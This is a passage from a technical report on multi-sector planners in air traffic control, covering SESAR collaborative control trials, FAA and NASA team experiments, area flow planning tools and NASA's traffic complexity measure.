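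The table extends this invented example to groups of one to four sectors, with the same 30 flights crossing every sector. It compares a planner who sets a level at every internal crossing with one who does so at one in ten.

| Tactical controllers | External levels | Internal levels, every crossing | Total | Internal levels, one crossing in ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
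| 2 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 3 | 63 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 6 | 66 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 9 | 69 |

If each level takes 30 seconds to set, a planner who sets every level is busy for 45 minutes of each hour with two tactical controllers and for all 60 with three. With four, the work would take 75 minutes. If the planner for three controllers coordinates only six of 60 crossings, instead of all 60, the total falls by 27 minutes to 33. This slightly understates the work, because the crossings that still need a level are the difficult ones. But even at three minutes for each of the six, the total is only 48 minutes.

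The saving depends on flights crossing more than one sector in the group. If three sectors had 30 flights each and no flight crossed more than one of them, the planner would have 90 flights with 180 entry and exit levels. All of those levels would be at the group's external boundaries, so a new rule for internal boundaries would not help that planner.

Late changes also cause more work in a larger group. If the downstream sector refuses 37,000 feet for a flight that crosses four sectors, the planner may have to revise three internal levels, and the first tactical controller may already have started the climb.

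In larger teams, tactical controllers are also more likely to need the planner at the same time. If each needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once 1% of the time in a team with two tactical controllers, 2.8% with three and 5.2% with four. The true figures are probably higher because real demands are not independent. A bunch of flights or a line of storms can affect every sector in the group together.

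### Standing agreements and SESAR's estimate

After the London trial, the SESAR Joint Undertaking expected that teams of three or four tactical controllers "might well be feasible", depending on the airspace. It had no trial of a coordinated-boundaries team that large to support this, and recommended testing such teams in low, medium and high traffic. The eATM Portal lists that work under PJ.10-01a, a "solution" (project strand) in the follow-on programme, SESAR 2020.

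The estimate depends on how many flight levels the planner has to arrange individually. In what SESAR calls systemised airspace, traffic follows fixed patterns, and standing agreements set most entry and exit levels. Such airspace is common around large airports, where arrivals and departures use the same routes all day.

Standing agreements can affect the planner's workload more than the number of sectors does. If they cover half of the 90 levels in the two-sector example, the planner has 45 left. The four-sector example has twice as many tactical controllers and 150 levels, but the planner has only about 38 left if agreements cover three-quarters of them. The workload does not fall quite that far, because the planner still has to check the flights covered by agreements for conflicts.

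Standing agreements can also make flights less efficient. An agreed level that keeps arrivals and departures apart on a busy afternoon may keep an aircraft low at night, when no traffic is in its way. *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, in the European Commission's CORDIS database of research projects, describes aircraft frequently levelling off as they pass between sectors. A centre could add standing agreements so that each planner can support more tactical controllers, but the extra fuel airlines burn would offset some of the saving.

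The SESAR Joint Undertaking expected internal coordination to grow until one planner could not sustain it where many flights need individual levels. It concluded that teams with more tactical controllers would then need collaborative control.

### What each controller decides under collaborative control

Under collaborative control, the planner sets overall targets for a flight's profile and leaves the tactical controllers to meet them. A tactical controller may give a flight a clearance (permission to fly a particular level or route) that takes it into a colleague's sector. The eATM Portal even allows one tactical controller to control traffic inside another's sector without prior coordination.

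For example, a flight at 33,000 feet might be due to cross west, middle and east sectors and leave at 37,000 feet. The west controller is free to start the climb when the flight is 16 nautical miles from the middle sector. If the aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute and climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, it will cross the boundary at 35,000 feet and reach 37,000 feet 16 nautical miles later.

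Under coordinated boundaries, the planner might set the internal level at 35,000 feet. The west controller clears the flight to that level, and the middle controller then clears it to 37,000 feet. If the middle controller's radio is busy when the pilot calls, the aircraft levels off and waits. Under collaborative control, the west controller can check the traffic in the first part of the middle sector and clear the flight straight to 37,000 feet. The pilot gets one clearance instead of two, and the planner doesn't have to set an internal level.

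SESAR 2020 developed two versions of this method. ENAIRE tested "unplanned boundaries", which remove the normal requirement for coordination within an area of two or more sectors. NATS developed "planned boundaries" for very complex airspace around airports. In that version, each flight has a default plan for its transfer between sectors, and controllers may depart from the plan when traffic allows.

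Controllers can use the default plan when they are too busy to improve a flight's profile. But if the planner chooses the default level for every crossing, the planner must again set the 60 internal levels in the three-sector example. The planned version therefore lets a planner support more tactical controllers only if standing agreements or software supply most of the defaults.

### Who keeps the aircraft apart

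According to the eATM Portal, under planned boundaries a controller who issues a clearance outside the default plan also takes responsibility for keeping that flight separated from other traffic. In the example, the west controller would be responsible for the whole climb, including the part inside the middle sector.

This rule works well as long as the other traffic does what the west controller expects. But if the middle controller steers an aircraft around a thunderstorm and into the path of the climb, the west controller cannot tell that aircraft to turn back, because its pilots are on the middle controller's frequency. The west controller can stop the climb or call the middle controller, and may have only a minute or two to do either.

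In the version that NATS describes, software reduces this risk by reserving part of each sector's airspace for the sector's own controller, based on what the flights there are likely to need, and leaving the rest for other controllers to use. Reserving more airspace leaves other controllers less room, but reserving less makes it more likely that an ordinary change of heading will take an aircraft into airspace that another controller is using.

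Two controllers may also want the same free airspace. The west controller might clear a flight through it by radio and enter the clearance in the system ten seconds later. Until then, the east controller's screen would still show the airspace as free. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* says that controllers will settle competing claims by coordinating, as they do now. The method therefore saves the most work where controllers seldom need the same airspace, and saves less as traffic increases.

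### What the screens must show

A tactical controller who may send a flight into another sector needs to see more than one who may not. The display must show the planned profile and latest clearance of each flight under a colleague's control, because either could take that flight into the path of a climbing aircraft. The controller also needs to know which airspace the system has reserved. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Improving flight efficiency by addressing airspace constraints* adds that everyone involved must see the possible results of a collaborative action.

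The planner needs to see the whole group of sectors, including the target for each flight and any predicted conflict between aircraft under different tactical controllers. A planner who saw only the outer boundaries could set a sensible exit level without noticing that two tactical controllers were about to send aircraft through the same airspace to reach it.

The eATM Portal calls for rules on which flights and conflicts appear beyond a sector's boundary. Without such rules, a display that showed everything to every controller would be hard to use. A rule based on distance alone might show the west controller a cruising aircraft that will never affect the sector and leave out a fast-climbing one slightly further away that will. A rule based on predicted paths would be better, but prediction errors could still make the display show the wrong flights.

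### Why false alarms become the next limit

Collaborative control removes many internal coordinations but relies more on conflict detection. With ten aircraft in each of three sectors, there are 135 possible pairs within sectors and 300 across them, for a total of 435. In many of those 300 pairs, the aircraft are too far apart to matter. But when controllers can send flights across boundaries without an agreed level, the software can't exclude a pair just because the aircraft are in different sectors.

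If traffic grows by half, to 15 aircraft per sector, the number of aircraft pairs in the group rises from 435 to 990. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of pairs, for example, false alarms would rise from about 9 to about 20.

The method can also make climbs harder to predict, because the software can no longer use an agreed level at the boundary to narrow down where the aircraft will be.

After the first real-time simulation of collaborative control, the SESAR Joint Undertaking recommended work on reducing false alarms as traffic density increases. The simulation used only medium-density traffic, so the problem was apparent well below the traffic levels at which a centre would most want relief for its planners.

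### Tests of collaborative control

The table-top exercise in Barcelona in December 2013 used one planner and three tactical controllers, a larger team than in the London trial. A fifth controller acted as the pilots. The controllers came from Britain, Portugal and Spain, and the exercise covered airspace between about 25,000 and 46,500 feet. Flights climbing from or descending towards Barcelona and the Balearic Islands crossed north–south and east–west cruising traffic. When a controller wanted to test an alternative level or route, the experts standing in for the computer drew the answer on a prepared sheet.

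According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the exercise proved that collaborative control was feasible. It also showed how much the controllers' decisions depended on having predictions and trusting them. But a table-top game could hardly reproduce a stream of false alarms in heavy traffic, so it is weak evidence that one planner could support three tactical controllers during a busy hour.

NATS and ENAIRE ran the next test in simulated terminal airspace, the area around airports where flights climb after takeoff and descend to land. This was the first real-time simulation of collaborative control with working software. The project had started late in the first SESAR programme, and it used a prototype platform that another project was already developing.

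The researchers collected only qualitative evidence. Controllers confirmed that flights should need fewer clearances to reach their exit point, and that one planner could support several tactical controllers at a lower cost. Their opinion carries some weight because they had worked traffic with the method. But without workload ratings or a measured traffic limit, their opinion gives no basis for choosing between three and four tactical controllers per team.

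The SESAR Joint Undertaking also asked for tests of other layouts, such as groups with side-by-side sectors, so the simulated sectors were probably stacked. Climbing and descending flights cross the boundaries between stacked sectors, but most cruising flights stay within one sector. Cruising flights also cross the boundaries between side-by-side sectors, so a good result with a stacked group may not carry over to a side-by-side one.

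In SESAR 2020, ENAIRE tested unplanned boundaries with several staffing arrangements. According to CORDIS, the exercise found that the planner needed to help detect and resolve risks throughout the collaborative area, while the tactical controllers should handle the other tactical tasks. This is the most useful finding on team size because it shows where some of the planner's saved time would go.

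In the three-sector example, reducing the internal levels from 60 to 6 removes 54 decisions. At 15 seconds each, that saves the planner 13.5 minutes an hour. If each conflict between sectors takes a minute and a half to examine and help resolve, nine conflicts an hour take up all the time saved. The number of internal levels rises in proportion to traffic, but the number of possible conflicts rises faster. Collaborative control may therefore help the planner much less at peak traffic than in moderate traffic.

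The ENAIRE result also makes the planner's job less like ordinary planning. A planner choosing an entry level for a flight 15 minutes away can usually pause the task briefly. A conflict between two aircraft already inside the area may need immediate attention, and the planner may have to leave several incoming offers unanswered while dealing with it.

NATS planned an exercise on its planned-boundaries version for January 2019. By then, the two providers had combined their methods into a single concept with many common requirements. CORDIS's *Controller Tools and Team Organisation for the Provision of Separation* lists a V2 set of documents for this work under the number PJ.10-01c, comprising operational requirements, a technical specification and a cost-benefit analysis. The project's public summaries give no maximum number of tactical controllers per planner.

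Work continued under two solution numbers in the programme's second wave. According to the eATM Portal, PJ.10-W2-70 covers the unplanned-boundaries method and any unfinished work on the en route multi-sector planner, including a planner who could move internal boundaries to balance workload. CORDIS's final account of the second-wave project, which covers the first half of 2023, reports on six solutions but not PJ.10-W2-70.

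It does include PJ.10-W2-73 CC, which took over the idea of reserved and free airspace. NATS had planned to validate a working prototype with controllers in spring 2022. For the period to June 2023, CORDIS records workshops, software development and the start of validation planning. It reports completed exercises for all five other solutions but none for this one. It lists the maturity as "V2-ongoing", which means that collaborative control had still not completed the feasibility stage nearly ten years after the Barcelona exercise.

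The purpose had also changed. The Barcelona team was meant to let one planner support more tactical controllers. The main expected benefits of the later solution are better flight profiles and fewer coordination agreements, and controllers could use it even if every sector kept its own planner. A successful trial would show that controllers can share airspace safely, but a centre would still have to find out how many tactical controllers one planner can support.

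### Letting software accept offers

With collaborative control inside the group, the planner in the three-sector example would have 60 external levels to settle. Software can take over part of that work by accepting routine offers from neighbouring sectors. NATS tried this during VP-304, the London simulation, in separate trials where one controller did both the planner's and the tactical controller's jobs. The software accepted most offers and referred between 1% and 13% to the controller.

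If a planner's sectors receive 120 offers an hour, a referral rate of 1% gives the planner about one decision an hour, while 13% gives about 16, or one every four minutes. Some of these decisions may take much longer than an ordinary offer, because the software has already accepted the easy ones.

Another concern from the trials was that automatic acceptance made controllers less aware of their upcoming work. A controller who accepts flights manually has to look at each one's level, route and timing, and gradually builds a picture of the next 15 minutes. If the software accepts a flight, the controller may first notice it when the pilot calls on the radio.

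Checking each offer for conflicts also doesn't prevent overload. Fifteen flights might arrive within ten minutes, each at a level clear of the others. Software that looked only for conflicts would accept all fifteen, even though the tactical controller would have to answer fifteen radio calls and monitor every flight. A human planner might notice the bunching after the first few offers and ask a neighbouring sector to delay or reroute some of the rest.

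A controller working alone sees the consequences directly when the traffic arrives. In a shared-planner team, the tactical controllers rely on the planner to warn them about a difficult period. But if software has accepted nearly all the flights, the planner may not know they are bunched together until a tactical controller asks for help.

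## The first American experiments: shared radar associate or area flow planner

American centres staff their sectors differently from European ones, which affects how many staff a shared planner could save. In many American centres, one tactical controller normally works a sector alone, and the supervisor adds a radar associate only when the traffic becomes complex. If three sectors each had a full team, sharing one associate among them would cut the staff from six to four. If the three tactical controllers were working alone, the shared associate would be a fourth person, and the centre would want some benefit in return.

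### The FAA's test with thirty controllers

The FAA tried two versions of a multi-sector planner at its technical centre in New Jersey. *Study of an ATC Baseline for the Evaluation of Team Configurations* (Willems, Heiney and Sollenberger, 2005) describes the experiment, which took place several years before the paper was published. A companion report on the controllers' conversations had come out in 2001. Thirty working controllers took part in ten teams of three. They had the radar displays, flight strips and telephone lines that American centres already used, but no software to predict conflicts or suggest routes.

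Each team worked the same block of airspace above 24,000 feet in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sectors | Job of the third controller |
|---|---|---|
| Three tactical controllers | 3 | Works the middle sector |
| Upstream radar associate | 2 | Assists the north controller and looks for conflicts that will occur later in the south sector |
| Airspace coordinator | 2 | Looks for conflicts and better routes in both sectors, and acts through other controllers |

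The upstream associate was an ordinary associate with an added duty. If two flights in the north sector were going to conflict in the south sector, the associate was supposed to have one of them moved before it left the north. The airspace coordinator did not assist a sector or talk to pilots. This job was closer to area flow planning, although the coordinator did not have a planner's tools.

The north and south controllers kept the same positions throughout, while the third controller changed jobs. Each run lasted 40 minutes. In the heavy runs, traffic was at the highest level a supervisor would let a tactical controller handle without an associate. In the light runs, it was low enough that a supervisor could have combined two sectors under one controller.

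### Why the tactical controllers' workload rose

Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 on a keypad. The north and south controllers gave higher ratings in both arrangements with a planner than when three tactical controllers divided the airspace, although the researchers had predicted that a planner would make the tactical controllers' job easier.

Sector size probably explains much of this. To keep the staff and the airspace constant, the researchers merged three sectors into two whenever the third controller became a planner. Each remaining tactical controller therefore had, on average, 50% more airspace. If work rose in proportion, the planner would have had to remove a third of it just to return the ratings to their original level.

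The experiment therefore can't show whether a planner would reduce workload in sectors that stay the same size. Willems and colleagues say sectors would stay the same size in a real centre. The results are useful to a supervisor who has three controllers and must decide whether the third should open another sector or plan for the other two. With this equipment, the other two had a lower workload when the third opened another sector.

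The third controller gave lower workload ratings on the keypad as coordinator than as tactical controller or upstream associate. The difference was small, and answers to a questionnaire after each run changed little. Willems and colleagues suggest that a coordinator could have taken on more duties. The coordinator had time to spare while the workload of the two tactical controllers had gone up, so the arrangement was not moving enough work to the coordinator.

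Controllers' response times to the workload prompt are consistent with this. In the coordinator runs, controllers answered more quickly as light-traffic runs went on and more slowly as heavy-traffic runs went on. Willems and colleagues take this as a sign that coordinators did not spread the work effectively in heavy traffic, when the tactical controllers most needed them to.

The computer records were more favourable to the planners. Teams made fewer route changes and cancelled fewer temporary altitudes when one member was planning, although the airspace and the flight plans were the same. Coordinators said they often kept flights out of the two sectors by having them moved to a lower altitude or sent on a direct route. But merging the sectors probably accounts for part of the reduction. Controllers often use a temporary altitude until the next sector can take the flight higher, and they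 need to do this less often when there is one fewer boundary.

Controllers gave fewer instructions but did not feel that their workload was lighter. Willems and colleagues suggest that routine instructions add little to perceived workload compared with predicting where aircraft will be and whether they will conflict. In the larger sectors, the tactical controllers handled each aircraft for longer and had to project its path further. They also reported a poorer grasp of where aircraft would be.

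### Calls to pilots and to other sectors

The north and south controllers each made the most radio calls when they worked with the upstream associate, fewer with the coordinator, and fewest when there were three sectors. But the team made fewer calls in total with either planner, because only two people were talking to pilots instead of three. The north controller, who had the most traffic, compensated by keeping each call shorter.

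Part of the fall in the team's total again comes from removing a sector. Each flight that crosses a boundary needs one call to send the pilot to the next frequency and another to answer when the pilot checks in. Larger sectors reduce the number of these calls with or without a planner.

The third controller mostly called the surrounding sectors. This controller used the telephone line fewer than five times to reach the two tactical controllers, and as coordinator made more than 100 calls to other sectors, or at least one every 24 seconds in a 40-minute run. The software counted each press of the talk switch, so one conversation could count several times, and the researchers recorded conversation within the team separately. Even so, the coordinator clearly spent much of the run arranging changes with people outside the team.

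Two staff members played the controllers of all the surrounding sectors, with instructions to approve whatever the planner asked for. A real controller in a lower sector would have had to find room for each flight the coordinator sent down, and would sometimes have refused. The experiment did not measure the burden that the coordinator's requests placed on the surrounding sectors.

The teams lost required separation 11 times inside their own sectors and 34 times between their sectors and surrounding ones. Willems and colleagues judged that the losses were worse, and affected more teams, in the arrangements with a planner, particularly in heavy traffic. They suggested that controllers may have mishandled or forgotten some handovers. There were too few losses for a statistical test, and mistakes by the people playing pilots may have caused some of them. But three-quarters of the losses occurred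 at the outer boundary, where coordinators arranged most of their changes. That is a good reason to put real controllers on both sides of the boundary in a later test.

### What the planner looked at

A head-mounted eye tracker recorded the third controller's gaze 60 times a second. The third controller looked mainly at the radar display when working as a tactical controller or coordinator. The upstream associate also consulted flight strips and a small text display, and spent more time shifting their gaze between them. People take in hardly any detail while their eyes are moving, so the associate gathered less information in the same period. The associate also looked at each item more briefly, which Willems and colleagues attribute to reading text.

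Willems and colleagues concluded that the coordinator relied on the radar display and that the display should be redesigned to suit the job. It shows where aircraft are now, but a coordinator looking for a shorter route also needs to know where each one is going. Controllers called up flight plans more often as coordinators than they did as tactical controllers or associates. As coordinators, they also had to keep zooming in and out to search the two sectors. Willems and colleagues suggest putting the flight plan information in the label beside each aircraft, so that the coordinator doesn't have to call it up one flight at a time.

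The eye-tracking result shows that the radar display held the coordinator's attention, but the coordinator had little else to look at. A planning display might have drawn just as much attention and been more useful. The coordinators thought that software for finding direct routes and for predicting and resolving conflicts would be important in their job. The north and south controllers, who never worked as coordinator, ranked only the conflict tools near the top.

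### Why the associate went back to tactical work

In light traffic, the upstream associate helped the south controller by dealing with problems early, as the researchers intended. In heavy traffic, the associate changed routes and altitudes for the north controller and largely stopped helping the south controller. In 2002, Willems and Heiney had reported a similar result from an FAA simulation. Busy associates had to choose between assisting the tactical controller and using their planning software, and they usually did not use the software.

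This is a reasonable choice for the associate. The north controller needed help immediately, while a conflict in the south sector might be ten minutes away and someone else might still resolve it. But it meant that the associate dropped the added duty in the traffic where it was most useful. Mainly for this reason, Willems and colleagues slightly favored the airspace coordinator, although their results did not show outright that either job had the greater effect.

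The controllers in the FAA study also firmly preferred a coordinator who worked through the tactical controllers to a multi-sector planner who sent instructions directly to pilots by data link. Asked to compare the two, they expected the coordinator to be safer, more helpful and less likely to interfere with their plans. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had tested a similar data-link planner, who lost track of the traffic and struggled with a cluttered display.

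They had not tried the direct version, so this is only an opinion. It is plausible, though, because a tactical controller responsible for keeping aircraft apart has to know about every turn and climb in the sector. In the later American designs, the planner likewise proposed a route for the tactical controller to approve and issue.

### The 2006 comparison

Kevin Corker of San Jose State University led the next experiment, in 2006, with researchers from NASA Ames. In a test area of three sectors, they compared a Multi-D planner, an area flow planner and no multi-sector planner to find out which kind of planner gave the sector controllers more support.

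The Multi-D planner, the remote radar associate that Smith and colleagues describe, served several sectors. The area flow planner rerouted selected flights before they reached the sectors and did not take on the associate's ordinary duties.

Suppose the middle sector is due to have 20 aircraft in half an hour and its tactical controller can manage 16. A Multi-D planner can help as a radar associate would, by checking for conflicts and agreeing levels with neighbouring sectors, but the tactical controller still has to talk to all 20 pilots and keep their aircraft separated. An area flow planner can look for four flights that could go around the sector with little delay. If the planner finds them in time, the tactical controller has only 16 aircraft to handle.

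The area flow planner reduced the tactical controllers' workload in the simulation, and *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Flow-Based Trajectory Management* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011) calls it the preferred version.

The preference makes sense given how American centres work. An associate can take over telephone calls and some of the checking, but removing a flight also saves the tactical controller the radio time it would have taken. The area flow planner also covered a period that no one else in the centre was watching closely, whereas a Multi-D planner duplicated a job that supervisors could already fill by sending an associate to a busy sector. American centres had "floating" associates, who moved between sectors as needed and could sit beside the controller they were helping.

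If the forecast is wrong, rerouting may send four flights on longer routes to avoid a sector that had room for them. It also adds traffic elsewhere. An associate who helps with 20 aircraft doesn't delay any of them, so an associate may be the better choice when the predicted peak is short or uncertain.

The 2006 test was also narrow, concentrating on how a planner and the tactical controllers worked together in one small area. It could not show how several planners would coordinate with each other, or how a planner would share the work with traffic managers and supervisors. The planner's tools for assessing traffic and for designing and coordinating routes were at an early stage, and the researchers improved them a great deal before the larger simulation in 2009.

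### Work for the sectors upstream

Both versions of the planner left much of the rerouting to sectors upstream of the planner's own group because of the distances involved. A jet that covers eight nautical miles a minute is 240 miles from a sector half an hour before it gets there, and 480 miles away an hour before. If sectors are about 100 miles across, the flight is still two to five sectors away. Only the tactical controller who has the flight on frequency can give the pilot a new route.

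A Multi-D planner looks less far ahead but has a similar problem, because a neighbouring sector has to make any change to a flight's entry level. In both cases, the controller who does the extra work is helping a colleague and may not benefit.

Suppose an area flow planner asks for 12 reroutes in an hour and each takes an upstream controller 45 seconds to check, read out and confirm. Spread evenly over three upstream sectors, the requests take three minutes of each controller's hour. If all 12 flights are following the same route through one sector, they take nine minutes of that controller's time, and the requests may well come close together. The reroutes are worth that time if the upstream sector is quiet and the downstream sector is about to overload, but not if both are busy.

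A test area of three sectors is badly suited to finding out which of these happens. The benefit appears in the workload ratings of the three controllers being tested, but much of the extra work falls on controllers outside the area. The FAA experiment had the same weakness, since its coordinator made more than 100 calls to people who always agreed. If every group of sectors in a centre had a planner, each tactical controller would benefit from reroutes but also have to carry them out for other controllers.

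Centres could assign the responsibility in different ways. With the American conflict prediction software already in use at Memphis and Indianapolis, the downstream team had to notice a problem and ask the upstream sector for a change. The downstream team has the stronger motive, since it will otherwise have to deal with the problem itself, but it depends on the upstream team's cooperation. With the FAA's upstream associate, the team controlling the aircraft also had the duty to act. That avoided a request between sectors, but in heavy traffic the associate put the north sector first.

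Data link can make each reroute quicker to issue, but the controller still has to check that it is safe in the sector's traffic. The planner also has to know when an upstream sector is too busy to be asked for a reroute, which requires a view well beyond the sectors the planner is trying to help.

### What the American choice says about shared planners

The 2006 result supports area flow planning more strongly than it counts against shared planners. The researchers compared the two jobs by how well they supported the sector controllers, which favours a planner who removes traffic. A shared planner is meant to save staff. If one person replaced three associates and the tactical controllers' workload stayed the same, the planner would have succeeded, but a workload scale would show no benefit. A fair test would compare one shared associate with a separate associate in each sector, and measure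 both staffing and workload.

Multi-D was also handicapped by placing the associate away from the controllers, which a shared planner does not require. An associate who sits beside a tactical controller can hear the radio, see which aircraft the controller is worried about and point to a conflict. A remote associate has to get the same information from a screen or a telephone line. The FAA considered location important enough to run a separate study of where its airspace coordinator should work. A poor result for a remote associate may therefore come from the distance, the number of sectors or both. The 2006 comparison could not separate these effects because it did not test a shared associate seated beside the controllers.

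The planners' tools also differed. The planner in the 2012 London simulation could test a flight level before offering it and had a display built for two sectors. The FAA's associate had to search for conflicts without software, on equipment designed for one sector. The London result is therefore the better guide to what one well-equipped planner can do for two tactical controllers.

The FAA's finding that a busy associate drops longer-term work is harder to dismiss. Better tools shorten each planning task, but they don't determine which task comes first. A shared planner has at least two tactical controllers who may need urgent help, and planning may stop for both while the planner helps one.

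The European planner has some protection from this, because planning is the main job. If that planner stops answering offers, neighbouring planners soon notice, because they are waiting for a flight level. The FAA's associate could stop looking for conflicts in the south sector without anyone asking why. An area flow planner could also neglect a distant problem without anyone noticing at first, but has less reason to, because there is no tactical controller to assist.

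## How an area flow planner works

NASA's researchers gave the area flow planner in the 2009 simulation a step-by-step procedure and a workstation that could forecast traffic in each sector, test new routes and send them to other people. *Multi Sector Planning Tools for Trajectory-Based Operations*, by Prevot, Mainini and Brasil, describes the tools and reports what operators thought of them.

### From forecast to new route

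Suppose that at 2:00 p.m. the software predicts 27 aircraft in one sector at some moment between 2:45 and 3:00. The sector's limit is 24. The FAA calls this limit the Monitor Alert Parameter and bases it on how long flights usually spend in the sector.

The planner first sees the problem in the load table, which forecasts traffic for each sector in 15-minute blocks. A cell can show the total number of aircraft that pass through the sector in that time, or the average or peak number there at once. The operators found the peak most useful. If 30 aircraft pass through a sector in 15 minutes but no more than 18 are there at once, the controller has to handle at most 18 at a time. Numbers below the limit are green, those at the limit are yellow and those above it are red.

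A load graph shows the forecast for one sector in much finer steps, up to an hour and a half ahead, so the planner can see how long a peak is expected to last. The planner may leave a peak of 27 aircraft alone if it lasts one minute, but has a better case for moving some aircraft if the count stays above 24 for ten minutes.

The planner then clicks on the red cell, and the traffic display highlights the 27 aircraft and dims the rest. Filters can narrow these to, for example, flights going to a particular airport or flights that will run into a storm between 10 and 50 minutes from now. Perhaps six of the 27 are heading for the same airport and will only clip the northern edge of the sector, so a slight turn would keep them out of it.

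To test that idea, the planner draws a box around several aircraft and drags their routes across the map together. This is called trial planning, and it doesn't change the real flight plans. As the routes move, the load table shows the new peak for each affected sector in a different colour. Moving four flights might reduce the crowded sector's peak from 27 to 23 but raise the peak in the sector to the north from 22 to 26. The planner could then move only two of them north and look for two others that could pass below the crowded sector. The software can also check the trial routes for conflicts and storms.

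When the load numbers look right, the planner sends the routes to the other planners and managers whose sectors they affect. The recipients can open the routes on their own screens, see how their load tables would change, and accept or reject the plan. They can also discuss it over the voice line.

The agreed routes then go to the tactical controllers who are talking to the aircraft. Each controller checks a route against the traffic in the sector and, if it is acceptable, sends it to the cockpit by data link with a short command. The system updates the flight's route and automatically notifies the planner of the controller's approval.

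The tactical controllers told Smith and colleagues that they cared more about whether a route was good than about who had designed it. But they wanted to know the reason for a route, and suggested adding "Wx" (weather) or "traffic" to the request. They also wanted to be able to make small changes. Knowing the reason would help them do this, because a controller who doesn't know why a flight is turning north might shorten the detour and send it back into the crowded sector.

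### When the planner could bypass the controller

The planner could send a new route straight to the aircraft if the first turn or other change was at least 30 minutes away. If a flight was 50 minutes from the overloaded sector but had to turn in ten minutes, the tactical controller had to review the route first.

A jet that is not due to turn onto a new route for half an hour will usually have left its current sector before it turns. The current controller would have little reason to check the new route, because the relevant traffic is in another controller's airspace. The controllers further along still have time to see the new route and object to it.

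Bypassing the controller can make a detour longer. If a flight is 35 minutes, or 280 miles, from a sector and needs to pass 30 miles to one side of it, turning now adds less than two miles. If the flight turns 30 minutes from now, it has only 40 miles left in which to move 30 miles sideways, and the detour adds ten miles. For flights near the 30-minute limit, the planner is often better off asking the controller.

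Prevot and colleagues call this a simplified rule for the simulation and say the exact rules for real operations still had to be worked out. For example, a real centre would have to decide whom a pilot should ask about a route that the controller on the frequency had not seen.

### Who deals with a problem as it gets closer

The area supervisor works up to 30 minutes ahead, the area flow planners work 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and the traffic management coordinator works more than 45 minutes ahead, so responsibility for a problem passes from one role to another as the problem gets closer.

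At 1:30 p.m., the overload in the example is at least 75 minutes away, and the coordinator handles it and can arrange changes with other centres. By 2:00, it is 45 to 60 minutes away, and both the coordinator and the planner can work on it. From 2:15, the planner handles it alone. If the sector still has too many aircraft at 2:30, the supervisor has to deal with it, perhaps by giving the tactical controller a radar associate.

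The 15-minute overlap gives the planner time to see what the coordinator has started. With a sharp boundary at 45 minutes, the coordinator might start negotiating a reroute with another centre at 46 minutes and have to hand the problem to the planner a minute later. The overlap also lets the coordinator leave a small problem to the planner, who has more time for individual flights.

Two people could still duplicate each other's work, so the operators asked for a mark on the load table, such as a green bar through a red number, to show that somebody had already acted. Prevot and colleagues report that this would have saved time and kept people from making several trial plans for the same aircraft.

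### Why a plain aircraft count misleads in bad weather

A thunderstorm can make a sector much harder to control without changing the number of aircraft in it. Flights need new routes, pilots and controllers talk more, and there is less airspace in which to keep aircraft apart. Some traffic may even avoid the sector, leaving the controller busier with fewer aircraft.

Prevot and Lee give an example in *Trajectory-Based Complexity (TBX)* from a simulation of three Kansas City sectors, numbered 90, 94 and 98, each with a limit of 24 aircraft. A storm lies over sector 94, and sector 98 is small, with many flights climbing or descending. Neither of these two sectors is due to reach its limit, so a manager looking only at aircraft counts would worry most about sector 90 and might send some of its flights into sector 98.

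NASA's complexity measure, however, predicts that in 15 to 30 minutes, controlling sector 94 will be as much work as controlling 28 aircraft in normal conditions, and sector 98 as much as 25. Sector 90 is also filling up with flights avoiding the storm. Moving aircraft from 90 to 98 would therefore add work to a sector that is already above its limit. Prevot and Lee suggest giving sectors 94 and 98 a second controller each and keeping two or three more aircraft out of all three sectors.

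### How the complexity measure works

One earlier family of complexity measures, called dynamic density, started with more than 50 factors and still had over ten after researchers cut the list down. The weights suited only the sectors used to fit them, and managers could not tell from a high score what to do. Prevot and Lee wanted a number that people could read like an aircraft count, so that "28" would mean the work of 28 ordinary aircraft.

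Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

TBX = *A* × *P* + *N* × *S*

*A* is the number of aircraft predicted to be in the sector. *P* is the product of the adjustments for sector size and weather. *N* is the sector's normal number of aircraft, which is 80% of its limit. *S* covers the less important factors, such as the number of climbing aircraft. To calculate *S*, the software subtracts 1 from each factor's adjustment, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results.

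Every adjustment equals 1 in normal conditions, so *P* is 1, *S* is 0 and the complexity equals the aircraft count. Adjustments are normally limited to values from 0 to 2, which stops one factor from dominating the result.

| Input | Normal value | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sector size | 100 by 100 nautical miles | Multiplies the count; a smaller sector gives a higher figure |
| Aircraft predicted to enter storms | None | Multiplies the count; doubles it when they equal half the sector's limit |
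| Climbing or descending aircraft | 20% of the limit | Adds or subtracts |
| Predicted losses of separation in the sector | 5% of the limit | Adds or subtracts |
| Aircraft with a predicted conflict here or further on | 10% of aircraft | Adds or subtracts |
| Aircraft without data link | Depends on the period studied | Adds or subtracts |

Sector size has a fairly weak effect. A sector with half the normal volume scores about 11% higher for the same traffic. Weather can have a much larger effect.

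For example, take a normal-sized sector with a limit of 24 and a forecast of 16 aircraft, several of them heading into a storm. If the weather adjustment is 1.5, the first part of the formula gives 24. If more flights than usual are climbing, the second part adds 2.4, based on a normal number of 19.2 aircraft, an adjustment of 1.25 and a weight of 0.5. The complexity is therefore 26.4, even with only 16 aircraft forecast.

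The planner can also use the formula to choose which aircraft to move. Removing any flight would lower an aircraft count by one, but the drop in complexity depends on the flight's route. Removing a flight that would have stayed clear of the storm lowers the complexity by 1.5, to 24.9. Removing one that was heading into the storm also lowers the weather adjustment. If the adjustment falls to 1.42, the complexity drops to 23.7, which is below the limit.

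Conflict prediction is usually reliable for no more than 20 or 30 minutes, so the software leaves conflicts out of longer forecasts. The area flow planner works mostly with these longer forecasts, in which the measure depends on the number of aircraft, the weather, the size of the sector, climbs and descents, and data link equipment. The weather forecast can have the largest effect on the result, and it also becomes less certain further ahead.

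### How well the measure matched controllers' workload

The best test of the measure came from the 2010 simulation, in which the researchers varied the share of aircraft with data link. Lee and Prevot, in *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments*, compared the complexity figures with ratings controllers gave every five minutes on a scale from 1 to 6. They had assumed that an aircraft without data link takes about a third more work than one with it.

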